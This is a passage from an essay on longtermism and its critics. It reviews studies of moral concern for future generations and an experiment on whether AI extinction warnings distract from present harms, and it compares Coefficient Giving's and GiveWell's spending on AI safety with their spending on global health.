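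Even after reading longtermist arguments, people gave their own circle more than 60 points and the whole of the future about a tenth. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, published in a psychology journal in April 2026, found the same ordering across 15 studies. It compared future people with groups that already receive little concern, including members of other human groups, animals and plants. Future people came last whether concern was unlimited or participants had to share out a fixed amount, even among participants who cared about all future generations, however distant. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) worked out how to measure that trait in *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence*, using eight studies with 6,866 participants. The trait is rare, and Law and colleagues cite estimates that between 3 and 20 per cent of Americans have it.

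Americans extend some moral concern to people far in the future. In The Conversation (2026), Law and Syropoulos describe two surveys with 1,000 respondents in all. On average, respondents thought that people living up to 28 generations from now, or about 700 years, deserve moral concern, and guessed that other Americans would extend it to 21 generations. They wanted governments to consider about 17 generations. Concern that extends 700 years can still be too weak to influence a budget, and Coleman and DeSteno found that people feel less empathy for future suffering. If ordinary people are biased in either direction, they favour the living. Critics who worry about neglect of present people have more reason to watch the few who control large sums than to watch the general public.

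Another line of research may explain why the suspicion persists despite this evidence. Syropoulos and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged someone who helped distant strangers rather than those close to them to be a less trustworthy friend or partner. That is a sensible concern when choosing a spouse, but it is about how people will behave, and the surveys measure only what people say. Nobody has published a good study of how longtermists treat their children. Couples who give away a tenth of their income have less to spend on their families, but that is different from ignoring their children, as Mrs Jellyby did.

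### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Attention is also limited in public debate. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested Crary's charge of distraction, but their result is less clear-cut than the title suggests.

Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions from real articles in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter. If warnings of catastrophe distracted people from AI's immediate harms, those who had read the warnings should have rated bias, misinformation and job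 losses lower than the control group did.

In the largest experiment, with 4,800 Americans, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't lower their ratings of immediate harms on any measure. People thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read. In an earlier experiment with 3,000 people in Britain and America, the extinction headlines did lower ratings of how much immediate harms would matter, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger experiment.

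Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments between February and June 2024, and people who have since read about extinction every week for two years might respond differently from people who read a few headlines. The ratings also have the same weakness as unlimited moral circles, because people could call both dangers serious without taking anything from either. A foundation with a fixed budget has to take money from one to spend more on the other.

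### Where the money goes

The largest funder associated with effective altruism is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It funds both global health and work on catastrophic risks, so its accounts show whether spending on one has grown at the expense of the other. GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose estimates Greaves and MacAskill used, directs money from many donors to programmes such as bednet distribution.

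Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more to AI safety than in all of 2025. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) covers its global health and wellbeing work, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) covers GiveWell's own grants.

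| Funder and purpose | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million by early autumn |
| Coefficient Giving, global health and farm animals | Over $400 million | $1 billion promised to GiveWell, plus other grants |
| GiveWell, all donors | $418 million | About $1 billion or more expected |

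The last two rows overlap because much of GiveWell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, so adding them would count some dollars twice. The AI figure covers technical research, security and training people for the field, but may not include grants for AI policy. With those cautions, Coefficient Giving split its 2025 spending about evenly between catastrophic risks and the health of people and animals alive now. Both sides have since grown very fast, but AI safety has grown faster, roughly sixfold in two years.

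The labels don't match the philosophical dispute exactly. Coefficient Giving says its work on AI is urgent because transformative systems may arrive within a few years, which is also a reason for a donor who cares only about people alive today to fund it. Farm animals are alive now, but they aren't the present people critics have in mind.

When governments cut foreign aid, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving put more money into global health. GiveWell paid for urgent gaps in 2025, and in 2026 it had spent about $50 million by July on gaps in family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention. It also lowered its cost-effectiveness threshold for programmes from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which it expects will lead to about $90 million in extra grants. Coefficient Giving set up a $165 million fund to help poorer countries decide which donor-funded health programmes to keep and how to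 pay for them. Together they committed $276 million to bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest grant in Coefficient Giving's history. Coefficient Giving's largest grant for AI safety was $160 million, to Resolution, a new research organisation.

At $5,000 per life saved, the Congo grant would save about 55,000 people. Nobody can give a comparable figure for Resolution, so Hoffman's complaint about feedback applies to funding too. The donors' response was also small compared with the loss. The United States alone had been spending roughly $12 billion a year on global health, and estimates of the deaths from its cuts run to hundreds of thousands.

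Musk and effective altruists acted in opposite ways over aid, though his critics sometimes treat them as parts of one movement. He boasted of destroying an agency that kept poor people alive, while the main longtermist funder increased its spending on them. The funder also gives the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it acquires by investing in AI and biosecurity companies, so that it doesn't profit from the industry it wants to make safer.

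Funders still face a trade-off. GiveWell reports that the needs it finds far exceed the money it expects to raise, so some of the money that went to AI safety could have saved children instead. A billion dollars would save 200,000 people at $5,000 each, though the cost per life would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out. A funder that supports both causes has put reducing the risk of catastrophe ahead of saving some of those children, and it owes them a justification, however generous it has been to others.

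The comparison may also change. Coefficient Giving originally promised GiveWell $175 million for 2026, and it calls the increase to $1 billion a "one-off surge", made partly because it expects other donors to arrive. It intends to keep expanding its AI work as long as it finds projects worth backing. If its global health spending falls back after 2027 and the new donors don't appear, the critics will have a much stronger case.
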